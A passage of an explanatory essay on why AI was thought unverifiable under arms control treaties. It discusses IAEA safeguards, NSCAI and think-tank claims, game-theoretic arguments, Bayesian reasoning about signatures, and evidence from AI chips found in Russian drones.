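# Why AI was thought unverifiable under arms control treaties before 2023, and how the arguments have held up

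## How compliance with an arms control treaty is verified

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states may develop, build, keep or use. States have signed them for more than a century, covering weapons such as poison gas, warships, nuclear missiles and land mines. Since the 2010s, diplomats, scholars and campaigners have debated whether treaties should also limit artificial intelligence (AI). The difficulty of checking compliance has held that debate back. A state that accepts a limit gives up something of military value, so it wants to know whether its rivals have done the same. Before 2023, many people who wrote about AI and arms control doubted that a state could find this out. Proposals to check compliance by tracking computer chips became prominent later.

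*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a definition of verification drawn from United Nations bodies, "the collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Computer scientists use the same word for checking that software behaves as expected, but a weapon whose software passes every such check can still break a treaty.

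No state has complete information about another, so states have to decide how much is enough. The usual American standard comes from Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense. In the wording that Mittelsteadt quotes, verification is effective if, when one side breaks the limits "in any militarily significant way", the other can detect it "in time to respond effectively" and deny the violator the benefit.

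Nitze used this argument to defend the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched medium-range missiles. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his Senate testimony, he conceded that the Soviets might hide some missiles in their vast territory and that no verification regime could rule this out. But he said a hidden force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and without flight tests the Soviets would be less confident each year that it would work.

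By his standard, anyone who calls a treaty unverifiable has to show that a government could hide enough cheating, for long enough, to benefit from it, and not just that it could hide some. Even a verification regime that falls short of this standard may be worth having because, as Mittelsteadt points out, a government that cannot be sure of escaping discovery may decide against cheating. Evidence that a treaty is hard to verify is therefore not enough to show that verifying it is impossible.

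### What a verifier needs

Four needs follow from Nitze's standard. First, nobody can detect a violation unless the treaty states what it limits and where the limit lies. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards and concluded that simple limits work best. Their example is "no gas", a focal point, meaning a rule that every party understands in the same way. Militaries must also be able to comply with the limit. In the early twentieth century, states agreed limits on submarine warfare, but these broke down in wartime once commanders found out how hard they were to follow.

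The controlled item must also leave a trace that an outsider can observe, such as radiation, heat or a building of unusual shape. Arms controllers call this a signature. Large items are much easier to observe. A satellite can count ships or missile silos without anyone's permission, and Cold War arms control relied heavily on such state-run tools, which treaties call national technical means. An international body can also monitor from a distance. The sensors of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, detect the seismic and acoustic waves of a nuclear explosion.

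Then there is time. Breakout time is how long a state needs to get from compliance to a militarily useful violation. Suppose that inspectors come every *T* days, that their analysis takes *a* days, and that other states need *r* days to organise a response. A clever cheat starts the moment the inspectors leave, so in the worst case the response comes *T + a + r* days later. Nitze's standard holds only if

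*T + a + r < b*,

where *b* is the breakout time. If *b* is a year, an inspection every few months may do. If *b* is an afternoon, no schedule of visits will help, and the verifier needs something that watches all the time.

When a banned activity leaves no trace visible from outside, inspectors have to enter the site, and the host has to let them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, explains why hosts hesitate. Information that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses, since a state that shows a rival its bases hold no banned weapons also gives that rival a list of targets. The article calls this the transparency-security trade-off. How much access a verifier needs depends partly on the stakes, because a treaty requires closer monitoring when one secret violation, such as a single nuclear weapon, could shift the balance of power. A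 treaty can fail because the inspected state won't tolerate the necessary access, even if the inspectors' instruments work perfectly.

### Nuclear safeguards as the model case

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed system of this kind. It uses methods it calls safeguards to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. An undated IAEA fact sheet lists 1,353 facilities and other locations, 25,600 seals, 1,414 surveillance cameras and 2,975 verifications in the field.

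The work starts with a declaration. A state tells the agency which nuclear facilities it has, how they are laid out and what material they hold. The agency then divides each facility into zones and does something close to bookkeeping. The IAEA gives the equation in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*:

*MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE*

*MUF* stands for "material unaccounted for", *PB* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out, and *PE* is the stock the operator physically finds at the end. A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and then finds 517 kg has 3 kg unaccounted for. MUF should be zero in a store of countable items, such as intact fuel assemblies, but it rarely is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error.

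Those measurement errors can be large enough to hide a diversion of nuclear material. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a relative uncertainty of 1 per cent in the material balance. At a plant with 800 kg of plutonium in its balance, one standard deviation is 8 kg, the amount the agency most wants to keep track of. The expected uncertainty for enrichment plants is lower, at 0.2 per cent.

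So the agency does not rely on accounting alone. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, which show whether anyone has opened them, and cameras cover the periods between visits. Where there are too many containers to measure, inspectors take a sample. The glossary's formula for the sample size is

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*,

where *N* is the number of containers, *β* the accepted chance of missing the theft, and *D* the smallest number of containers a thief must empty to get the amount in question. Take a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. Anyone who wants 8 kg has to empty four. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the empty ones, inspectors must check 44; if a 50 per cent chance will do, 16 are enough. That is one reason why the IAEA promises "credible" assurance and says outright that absolute assurance is out of reach.

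None of this finds a plant that the state never declared. In the early 1990s, undeclared nuclear material and activities came to light in some states already under full safeguards. The agency responded with a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors also use environmental sampling to look for undeclared activities. They wipe a surface with very clean cotton, and a laboratory looks for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The composition of these particles can reveal what people handle in the building or handled there in the past.

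The inspection schedule is based on the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and its goals for timely detection are given in IAEA presentation slides.

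| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or other unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

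Fissile material is well suited to verification. It is a substance with a fixed physical identity, and a treaty can set its limit in kilograms. It gives off radiation, leaves particles on walls and clothes, and requires special plants to make. Although it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, inspectors have still been able to verify it because they can track the material itself and check whether any is missing.

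The system is less timely than its reputation suggests. The IAEA estimates that a state that already holds plutonium metal could convert it into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, while the goal for detecting its removal is a month. The estimate assumes the state has already built and tested everything else, and it leaves out transport and final assembly, so a real breakout would probably take longer. Still, the inequality above does not clearly hold for the most dangerous material.

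The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum for a bomb and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. He estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at member states' expense, so the threshold for a significant violation depends partly on budgets.

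Inspectors' access is also limited. A state can ask the agency to draw a special accounting zone around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves the zone. A more important limit is that comprehensive safeguards, which cover all peaceful nuclear activity, apply only in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) admit inspectors only to facilities that the agency picks from a list they offer. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements covering specified items only. The model case of nuclear safeguards thus succeeds partly because the most intrusive inspections fall on countries with no declared arsenal to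 protect.

### Biological weapons, a worse fit

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Its members spent years negotiating one, until the talks collapsed in 2001. Verification of the convention was still under debate in 2010, when UNIDIR, the UN disarmament institute, published an article on that debate in *Arms control verification*, an issue of its journal.

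All four needs are hard to meet under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans agents according to their purpose, so a bacterium that is legal in a vaccine laboratory is illegal in a weapons programme. Fermenters for vaccines look much like fermenters for anthrax. Counting kilograms achieves little because a vial can be grown into a stockpile within weeks. Pharmaceutical companies also have trade secrets they do not want foreign inspectors to see. The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a vast secret weapons programme for years afterwards.

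Scharre and Lamberth nonetheless count the modern ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, even though some states violated it. They judge success by whether states on the whole held back, and most did. A treaty can therefore do some good even where verification is poor, but that will do little to reassure a government that fears a rival could secretly gain a decisive advantage. Other technologies raised this problem before AI.

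### What a treaty on AI might control

Modern AI systems are first trained and then run. In training, a developer feeds large amounts of data through a program that adjusts its many internal numbers until it does its task well. These numbers, called model weights, make up the finished model and fit in a file that people can copy like any other. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or spot a vehicle in a camera image, is called inference. Both stages need compute, which means chips and the processing they do. Engineers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training a leading model takes far more compute than answering one question with it.

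A treaty could apply at either stage, and the verifier's job would differ greatly between them. One kind of treaty would govern AI inside weapons, and might require that a person approve every decision to fire. Such a treaty would control what a particular machine does, so an inspector would have to find out whether software or a person gives the order. Mittelsteadt deals with this case, asking whether a system such as a military drone contains AI and what the AI can command. He focuses on inference chips because the drone only runs a finished model. He chose the subject because many proposals for AI arms control at the time were about such weapons.

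The other kind of treaty would govern the development of AI models, whatever their later use. It might forbid training above a certain amount of compute, or require safety tests before a developer trains a more capable system. Inspectors would deal with data centres and the companies and ministries that run them, and may never need to examine a drone. An objection that rules out one kind of treaty can therefore be irrelevant to the other. For example, a soldier could load new software onto a drone an hour after the inspectors leave. This is a serious problem for a rule about drones, but it has very little bearing on whether a state could hide the training of a large model.

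## Who said AI could not be verified, and how strongly

The strongest official claim that AI could not be verified was about weapons, and came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was its vice-chairman. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a summary of the weapons chapter in its March 2021 final report, the commission wrote that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". A columnist for The Cipher Brief, a national security website, quoted the same words from a draft released for public comment that January, so the commission had time to reconsider them.

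The word "currently" matters because the commission wanted the situation to change. In the same sentence, it said states would probably need effective verification before agreeing to any legally binding restrictions on AI capabilities. It also asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to lead work on suitable technologies, which suggests it did not think the problem insoluble.

However, the commission wanted that research to produce technologies that would give other countries confidence that a weapon "is working as intended" without revealing sensitive operational details. A weapon that works as intended can still break a treaty, so the research would do more to reassure a rival about accidents than to show whether the weapon's owner was complying.

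The commission also opposed a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, only partly because of verification. It judged that properly designed and tested weapons can comply with the law of war if a human commander or operator authorises their use. It considered the Pentagon's procedures good enough to ensure this and saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous ones. According to Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commissioners thought a treaty would deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons, while commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". Good inspections could expose a broken commitment but would not change a government's wish to keep the weapons, so even perfect verification might not have persuaded the commission to support a ban.

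Klare notes that Congress had told the commission to consider how the United States could maintain a technological advantage in AI. This mandate doesn't make the commission's technical judgement wrong. But the chapter summary states that judgement in a subordinate clause and offers no evidence for it, so it is weak support for the claim that verification is impossible.

### What other authors claimed

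Two think-tank papers on military AI came out within weeks of the commission's report, and both were more cautious. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called arms control for military AI "worthy of exploration" but beyond its scope, so it took no position on whether states could verify such agreements.

Horowitz and Scharre instead proposed confidence-building measures, such as notification or dialogue, which lower the risk of war without limiting weapons. They drew on two Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the second, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. For AI, Horowitz and Scharre suggested talks between academics and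 direct channels through which one military could ask another how its autonomous vehicles would behave. They also suggested that states could mark vehicles to show how autonomous they are, or keep them out of certain areas.

Such measures avoid the verification problem only if they require little of states. Talks between academics do not commit their governments to anything, but a code of conduct is riskier. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a country might cut its investment in military AI because it believed its rivals were following the code, and would then be exposed if they cheated. They thought this a particular concern for democracies, which are often more likely to comply with what they sign. They therefore expected states to prefer informal codes with few restraints.

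Confidence-building measures have also had mixed results historically. Those on the India-China border did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with earlier agreements. Horowitz and Scharre think this restraint probably reduced deaths.

Mittelsteadt did write that verification seems "impossible", but only if inspectors have to treat a drone as a single block and read all the software in it. He rejected that assumption and proposed that inspectors look only at the parts that matter to the treaty, such as the one that releases weapons. He attributed the all-or-nothing view to "many experts", but his note cites only a 2014 article by Mark Gubrud for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which is thin evidence for a consensus. He described his own proposals as "a list of possibilities, not answers" that engineers would have to test.

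In October 2022, Scharre and Lamberth took up the subject the CNAS paper had set aside. They expected a ban on all military uses of AI to fail, but thought states might agree to limit particular uses. They wrote that the hurdles to verification were significant but "not insurmountable in all instances", and listed several possible ways to check compliance, including restricting the chips that AI systems run on. They also warned against expecting quick results. By their count, the leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, and many of these efforts led to no agreement or to one that broke down in war.

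European researchers had raised related doubts earlier. In *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, published by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), Lueck (2019) argued that AI should itself be subject to arms control because it is becoming the core of modern weapons. He also found that it eludes many kinds of limit, whether on the number of weapons or on their qualities. This claim concerns writing a rule, which comes before checking compliance with it. Lueck was more hopeful about AI as a tool for inspectors, and thought its ability to process large amounts of information could help them verify other agreements.

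Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, was not a sceptic about verification. He drew three lessons from the history of nuclear weapons: norms can slow the spread of a weapon, organised communities of experts can bring about arms control, and complex systems will keep having accidents. His main warning was that such accidents make assurances of "meaningful human control" over military AI largely inadequate. This is a doubt about whether a state can control its own machines, and it would remain even if inspectors had confirmed that a person was in charge.

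UNIDIR's *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, 2020) discussed the challenges of verification as one of several topics, along with possible technical controls, a certification process for military AI and the features of successful confidence-building measures.

| Work | Subject | Claim about verification | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | AI-enabled and autonomous weapons | "Currently technically unverifiable" | No global ban; research on verification; dialogue with Russia and China |
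| Mittelsteadt | AI inside machines such as drones | Seems impossible only if inspectors must examine the whole system | Engineering research, shared with other countries so that they trust it |
| Scharre and Lamberth | Military uses of AI | Challenging, but possible in some cases | Limits on specific uses; talks that include AI scientists |
| Lueck | Machine learning in weapons | None as strong as "unverifiable"; AI eludes many kinds of limit | Military transparency and confidence-building |
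| CNAS | Military uses of AI | None; arms control outside the paper's scope | Confidence-building measures |
| Maas | Military uses of AI | None | Norms and communities of experts |

Of these sources, only the commission called AI arms control unverifiable outright, and it qualified the claim with "currently". All six works are about military AI. None of them tries to show that a state could secretly train a large civilian model, so they cannot settle whether a treaty on AI development would be verifiable.

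### Whether an agreement needs verification

The commission thought countries could usefully make commitments about AI, although people who call it unverifiable often conclude that no agreement is possible. In the same chapter it urged the United States to declare that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It conceded that such commitments "would not be verifiable" but thought they "could still be stabilizing". The commission argued that a government has less incentive to automate its nuclear command in risky ways if it is confident that others are not doing so.

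The commission wrongly described this situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma. The mistake matters because an unverified promise is worth nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government scores the outcomes 4 if neither side automates, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the rival does. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on their order.

The remaining score is for automating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma this is the best outcome, say 6. The government then does better by automating, whatever it believes its rival will do, and so the rival's promise makes no difference: 6 is more than 4, and 2 is more than 0.

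Now suppose that automating alone scores only 3, because a machine that can start a nuclear war is dangerous to its owner as well. If *p* is the probability that the rival is holding back, the government should hold back too when

*4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)*,

which is true when *p* is greater than two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side wants to hold back as long as it is confident enough that the other will. A public pledge or a conversation between generals might supply that confidence without a single inspection. This second game fits the commission's argument.

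Verification matters most in the first game. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the rival to respond in kind. Cheating on a rival who keeps the agreement then scores 6 with probability *1 − d* and 2 with probability *d*, so cheating stops paying when

*6(1 − d) + 2d < 4*,

or when *d* is greater than one-half. States can therefore do without verification if secret cheating would gain them little. They need it when a weapon would give its only owner a large advantage.

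Governments may also see their strategic situation differently. The commission acknowledged in a footnote that some leaders might automate their nuclear forces for other reasons, particularly if they trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order. It thought a political agreement was unlikely to address that.

Past treaties fit this pattern fairly well. Scharre and Lamberth name four agreements that have had no formal verification regime:

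- the 1899 declaration against expanding bullets
- the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas
- the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose rules cover, among other things, weapons that leave undetectable fragments in the body
- the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), a nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited large warships, had no verification provision either. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states need some way to observe whether a competitor is complying, and that formal inspection is only one option.

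Battleships take years to build, and other navies can watch their construction. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, and armies can detect a gas attack without inspectors. Before the protocol was ratified, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound by it if another country broke it, which left them free to retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth believe that fear of such reprisals restrained armies more than the law did. They point out that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind.

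States also gave up little under some of the agreements. Scharre and Lamberth observe that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. Armies had other ammunition when they gave up expanding bullets, so a rival that cheated would have gained no decisive advantage.

SORT is a weaker example than it looks, because for most of the time it was in force, the two sides still had a verification regime under an older treaty, START. START stayed in force until December 2009, and its inspections gave both governments information about each other's nuclear forces.

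These precedents help only some proposals for AI weapons. If states banned a whole class of armed drones, the first attack with one would reveal the violation, much as a gas attack does. But if the rule were that a person must approve every decision to fire, a state could break it in battle without being discovered, because soldiers under fire cannot tell whether a person or a program chose them as the target. The nuclear pledge has the same weakness. Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary would probably be unable to observe limits on AI's role in nuclear command.

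States often sign treaties that nobody checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body with rights of access confirms what states report. Below that are agreements under which states report on themselves, and then those that only let states raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, had no oversight at all.

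This figure shows that states do sometimes sign agreements they cannot verify. The researchers counted types of oversight, not violations, so it does not show that the unverified agreements worked. They call the lack of oversight a political choice, and a fragile one, because nothing slows the collapse of such treaties once states stop trusting each other.

### What these authors and others have said since

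In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article for the Texas National Security Review, Lamberth and Scharre still described arms control for AI as difficult but possible in some circumstances, and still saw several ways states might verify it. They also pointed to successful agreements that were not legally binding, and to cases where states cooperated without any formal agreement.

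Supporters of confidence-building measures have since gained some real examples. A later essay in the same journal, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that sixty countries have endorsed. It also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, in which militaries would share information about the systems they deploy.

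According to the same essay, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The commission had recommended a similar commitment in 2021, even though it expected that nobody would be able to verify it. The two governments made the commitment despite that problem, but outsiders cannot observe whether it has restrained either of them.

More recent work has also moved beyond weapons. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The contributors collectively argue that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, which is a broader and milder criticism than calling AGI unverifiable. They also propose alternatives, including an "AI cartel"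 that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Its members would still need a way to tell the two apart and to check that the others were respecting the distinction.

Wan and colleagues see the main obstacle as political. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty that gave the United States and Russia a formal way to monitor each other's nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. "The lesson is not that verification is impossible", they write, but they say it takes mutual trust at a moment when both sides are highly vulnerable.

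The part about trust is doubtful. Wan and colleagues themselves observe that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. That sounds more like fear than trust, and fear better explains why states would accept inspectors. If fear is the reason, poor relations between the United States and China do not by themselves rule out a verified agreement on AI. Both governments would have to fear secret cheating more than they dislike being inspected, and the inspections would have to work.

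## The argument that AI leaves no detectable signature

A treaty on AI weapons would limit what a machine's software does, and software does not change the machine's shape. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a "smart" bomb, missile or car may look the same as a "dumb" one of the same type. Outsiders might see the cameras and other sensors that an autonomous vehicle uses to navigate, but not the algorithm that interprets the images. A satellite photograph of an airfield could show how many drones a state has without showing whether any of them choose their own targets.

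Mittelsteadt calls this problem invisibility and thinks it affects both the production and use of AI. He writes that "no standard set of inputs" creates AI, since each system combines its own sensors, communications links and chips. But every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, so inspectors know what radiation and facilities to look for without knowing the weapon's design. PRIF's *Machine Learning-powered AI in Arms Control*, a summary of Lueck's report, makes the general point that states originally designed arms control to monitor physical objects, such as mines and small arms.

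However, it doesn't follow that a treaty on AI weapons would be unverifiable. Inspectors usually infer a violation from something that tends to accompany it, such as uranium particles on a wall. The argument works only if nothing of this kind accompanies banned software.

Running software does leave a physical trace, because computers emit faint electromagnetic radiation as they process code. Mittelsteadt concluded that inspectors could not use these emissions, known as Van Eck radiation, to identify an AI system. A computer runs several programs at once, so the intercepted instructions are mixed together. They are also in machine code, strings of ones and zeros that often differ between types of processor. He thought a sensor fixed to a drone might detect changes made to the drone's software after an inspection, but would be unlikely to show whether the drone contained AI.

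### How much a sign can reveal

A trace helps inspectors only if it is more common when a state is cheating than when it is not. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference a sign makes. If *V* is a violation, *C* is compliance and *S* is the sign, then

*P(V | S) = P(S | V) × P(V) / [P(S | V) × P(V) + P(S | C) × P(C)]*,

where *P(V | S)* is the probability of a violation once inspectors have seen the sign.

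Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and then find a sign that appears in 90 per cent of violations and 5 per cent of compliant cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 would be violations, and 90 of those would show the sign. Of the 900 compliant cases, 45 would show it. So 90 of the 135 cases with the sign are violations, and the probability of cheating rises to about 67 per cent. If the inspectors look for the sign and don't find it, the probability falls to about 1 per cent, so the search can also produce evidence of compliance.

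If the sign also appeared in 90 per cent of compliant cases, it would turn up in 90 violations and 810 compliant cases. The probability of cheating when inspectors saw the sign would then be 10 per cent, the same as before they looked.

If AI leaves no detectable signature, every sign of AI must be equally common among states that cheat and states that comply. This is a strong claim, because a single sign that distinguished the two groups would refute it. A narrower claim is easier to defend, namely that any such signs exist only inside the weapon, where inspectors cannot look without the owner's permission.

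### Limiting features that outsiders can see

Even if inspectors cannot detect AI, a treaty could limit other features of a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules about features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance or payload. If states worry about swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, and nobody would need to determine which ones used AI.

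States did something similar in the Cold War. They were worried about nuclear warheads, which are hard to see inside a missile, so several treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile. The INF Treaty, for example, defined the missiles it banned by their range, not their warheads. A rule that covered only nuclear-armed missiles would have let both sides keep some conventional ones, but Scharre and Lamberth note that it would have been harder to verify.

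Such a rule makes states give up permitted weapons along with the dangerous ones. That was tolerable for some missiles, but it would be a very large sacrifice for drones today. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026, in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, that the defences of the Zaporizhzhia area alone included about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Armies that depend this much on drones are unlikely to give up all of them to get rid of the autonomous ones. Scharre and Lamberth themselves consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it.

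AI targeting is also no longer confined to one visible class of weapon. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the same small AI computer to four families of Russian weapon, including a long-range attack drone and a cruise missile. A ban on small armed drones would miss both of these, while covering all four families would mean banning much of a modern air force's stock of missiles and drones.

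Rules about size and weight can also become outdated. Scharre and Lamberth found that advance bans on new weapons work better when they address what a weapon is meant to do than when they rely on technical details. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but forgot about gas released from canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War. Similarly, if a treaty banned armed drones below 25 kg, states could build one that weighs 26 kg.

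A treaty can therefore be verifiable even if the capability it targets is invisible, as long as states can find a visible feature to limit instead. This approach works best early, before armies come to rely on weapons with that feature.

### Regulating how weapons behave

States could also regulate what an AI system does rather than how it reaches its decisions. Scharre and Lamberth compare this to the idea of a "no cities" rule for bombing, which let states own bombers but restricted how they used them. States could similarly agree how far uncrewed ships must keep from other vessels, or how an armed robot should signal that it is about to use force. Each navy could write its own software, and the others would judge only how its ships behaved.

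This should work well for ships, because other navies worry about how a ship behaves. A captain trying to avoid a collision does not care whether a person or a program is steering the other vessel. It works badly for a rule that a person must approve every strike, because the people under attack cannot tell whether a person approved it.

The approach fails completely where there is no behaviour to observe, as with limits on AI in nuclear command. Only a launch might reveal a violation there, and that would be far too late to meet Nitze's standard. Good behaviour is also weak evidence of how a weapon will act in future, since a software update can change its behaviour.

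Even visible behaviour can be hard to interpret. Early in the Second World War, Hitler refrained from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would respond in kind. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake one night, and Britain retaliated. The British could see where the bombs had fallen, but they couldn't see that the crews had lost their way. Victims of a faulty autonomous weapon would likewise be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate breach.

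A strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how much an observer can learn about a drone from outside. Tom's Hardware, relaying an investigation by the New York Times, describes about half a dozen Russian drones flying towards a petrol station. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering below. Ukrainian air defence officials said that none of the drones emitted radio traffic, which suggests that no pilot was steering them at the end. Radio silence does not show that the drone chose its own target, because a simple drone that flies to fixed coordinates would be just as silent. Investigators had to examine the wreckage to find out whether it had.

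### Looking for AI chips

To detect AI that can't be seen from outside, Mittelsteadt proposed opening the weapon and examining its hardware. AI software performs huge numbers of similar calculations, mostly multiplying grids of numbers. AI chips speed this up by doing many calculations in parallel, storing numbers with fewer decimal places and keeping memory close to the processors. He expected armies to want these chips, especially in large drones and vehicles that have to react immediately.

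In Mittelsteadt's scheme, an inspector would first check whether the part of a drone that fires its weapons contains an AI chip, then check that nothing connects this part to an AI elsewhere in the drone. If the drone passed both checks, a program would probably not be making the decision to fire. Inspecting a circuit board reveals far fewer secrets than reading the software, so Mittelsteadt thought states might find this easier to accept. He called the method blunt, and wanted inspectors to use it as a "first pass" to decide which weapons needed a closer look.

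The method depends on AI chips being common in AI weapons and easy to recognise. He relied on a forecast that, within five years, 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for one kind of task. From this he inferred that inspectors could soon use chips to recognise most AI systems built into machines.

The forecast itself was narrower. McKinsey's *Artificial-intelligence hardware*, published in January 2019, expected that by 2025 ASICs would make up about 70 per cent of the market for "edge" inference, which runs on a device such as a car rather than in a data centre. In data centres, it expected ordinary central processing units (CPUs) to keep 50 per cent of the inference market, with ASICs at 40 per cent. This correction does not weaken Mittelsteadt's case much, because a drone is an edge device. A bigger problem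 is that the forecast covered sales across the whole market, so it does not show how many weapons would contain ASICs.

Specialised AI circuits have since spread widely, but often inside chips that also do other things. *Key Trends Shaping the Semiconductor Industry in 2026*, an industry post from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, reports that AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Apple and dozens of other companies have released neural processing units, which are circuits for running AI models. Their designs are incompatible with one another, so an inspector would have to recognise many kinds.

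The Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and cameras, is an example of this mixture. Investigators keep finding it in Russian weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* describes one version, which has up to eight ordinary processor cores, a graphics processor, and several circuits for AI and image processing. An engineer might choose it just to process video, and the finished drone would still contain an AI chip.

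Mittelsteadt also conceded that a weapon without an AI chip can still contain AI, since CPUs can run the same algorithms, though often more slowly. He thought CPUs might be enough for small drones, and that better processors or more efficient software could make them enough for larger ones. He argued that a weapon too slow to be a serious threat would not matter much to a treaty. This is reasonable for an expensive drone that has to react within a fraction of a second, but less so for a cheap one that only has to recognise a parked fuel truck.

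The table uses Bayes' rule to show how both developments weaken the test. It assumes the same 10 per cent suspicion as before and a treaty that requires a person to approve each target. The percentages for how common the chips are were invented for illustration.

| Assumed situation | Violating drones with an AI chip | Compliant drones with an AI chip | Probability of a violation if a chip is found | If no chip is found |
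|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few compliant drones use AI chips | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| Most compliant drones use them too | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Cheats often use ordinary processors | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

As AI chips become common in permitted weapons, finding one becomes weaker evidence of a violation. If inspectors find none, that still suggests compliance, as long as violators need the chips. Once ordinary processors are good enough to replace them, searching for AI chips won't help inspectors detect violations or confirm compliance.

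### What investigators found inside Russian weapons

The war in Ukraine has come close to providing a field test of Mittelsteadt's idea. In June 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that Ukraine's defence intelligence agency had found a computer built on the Jetson Orin inside the V2U, a Russian strike drone. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets on its own.

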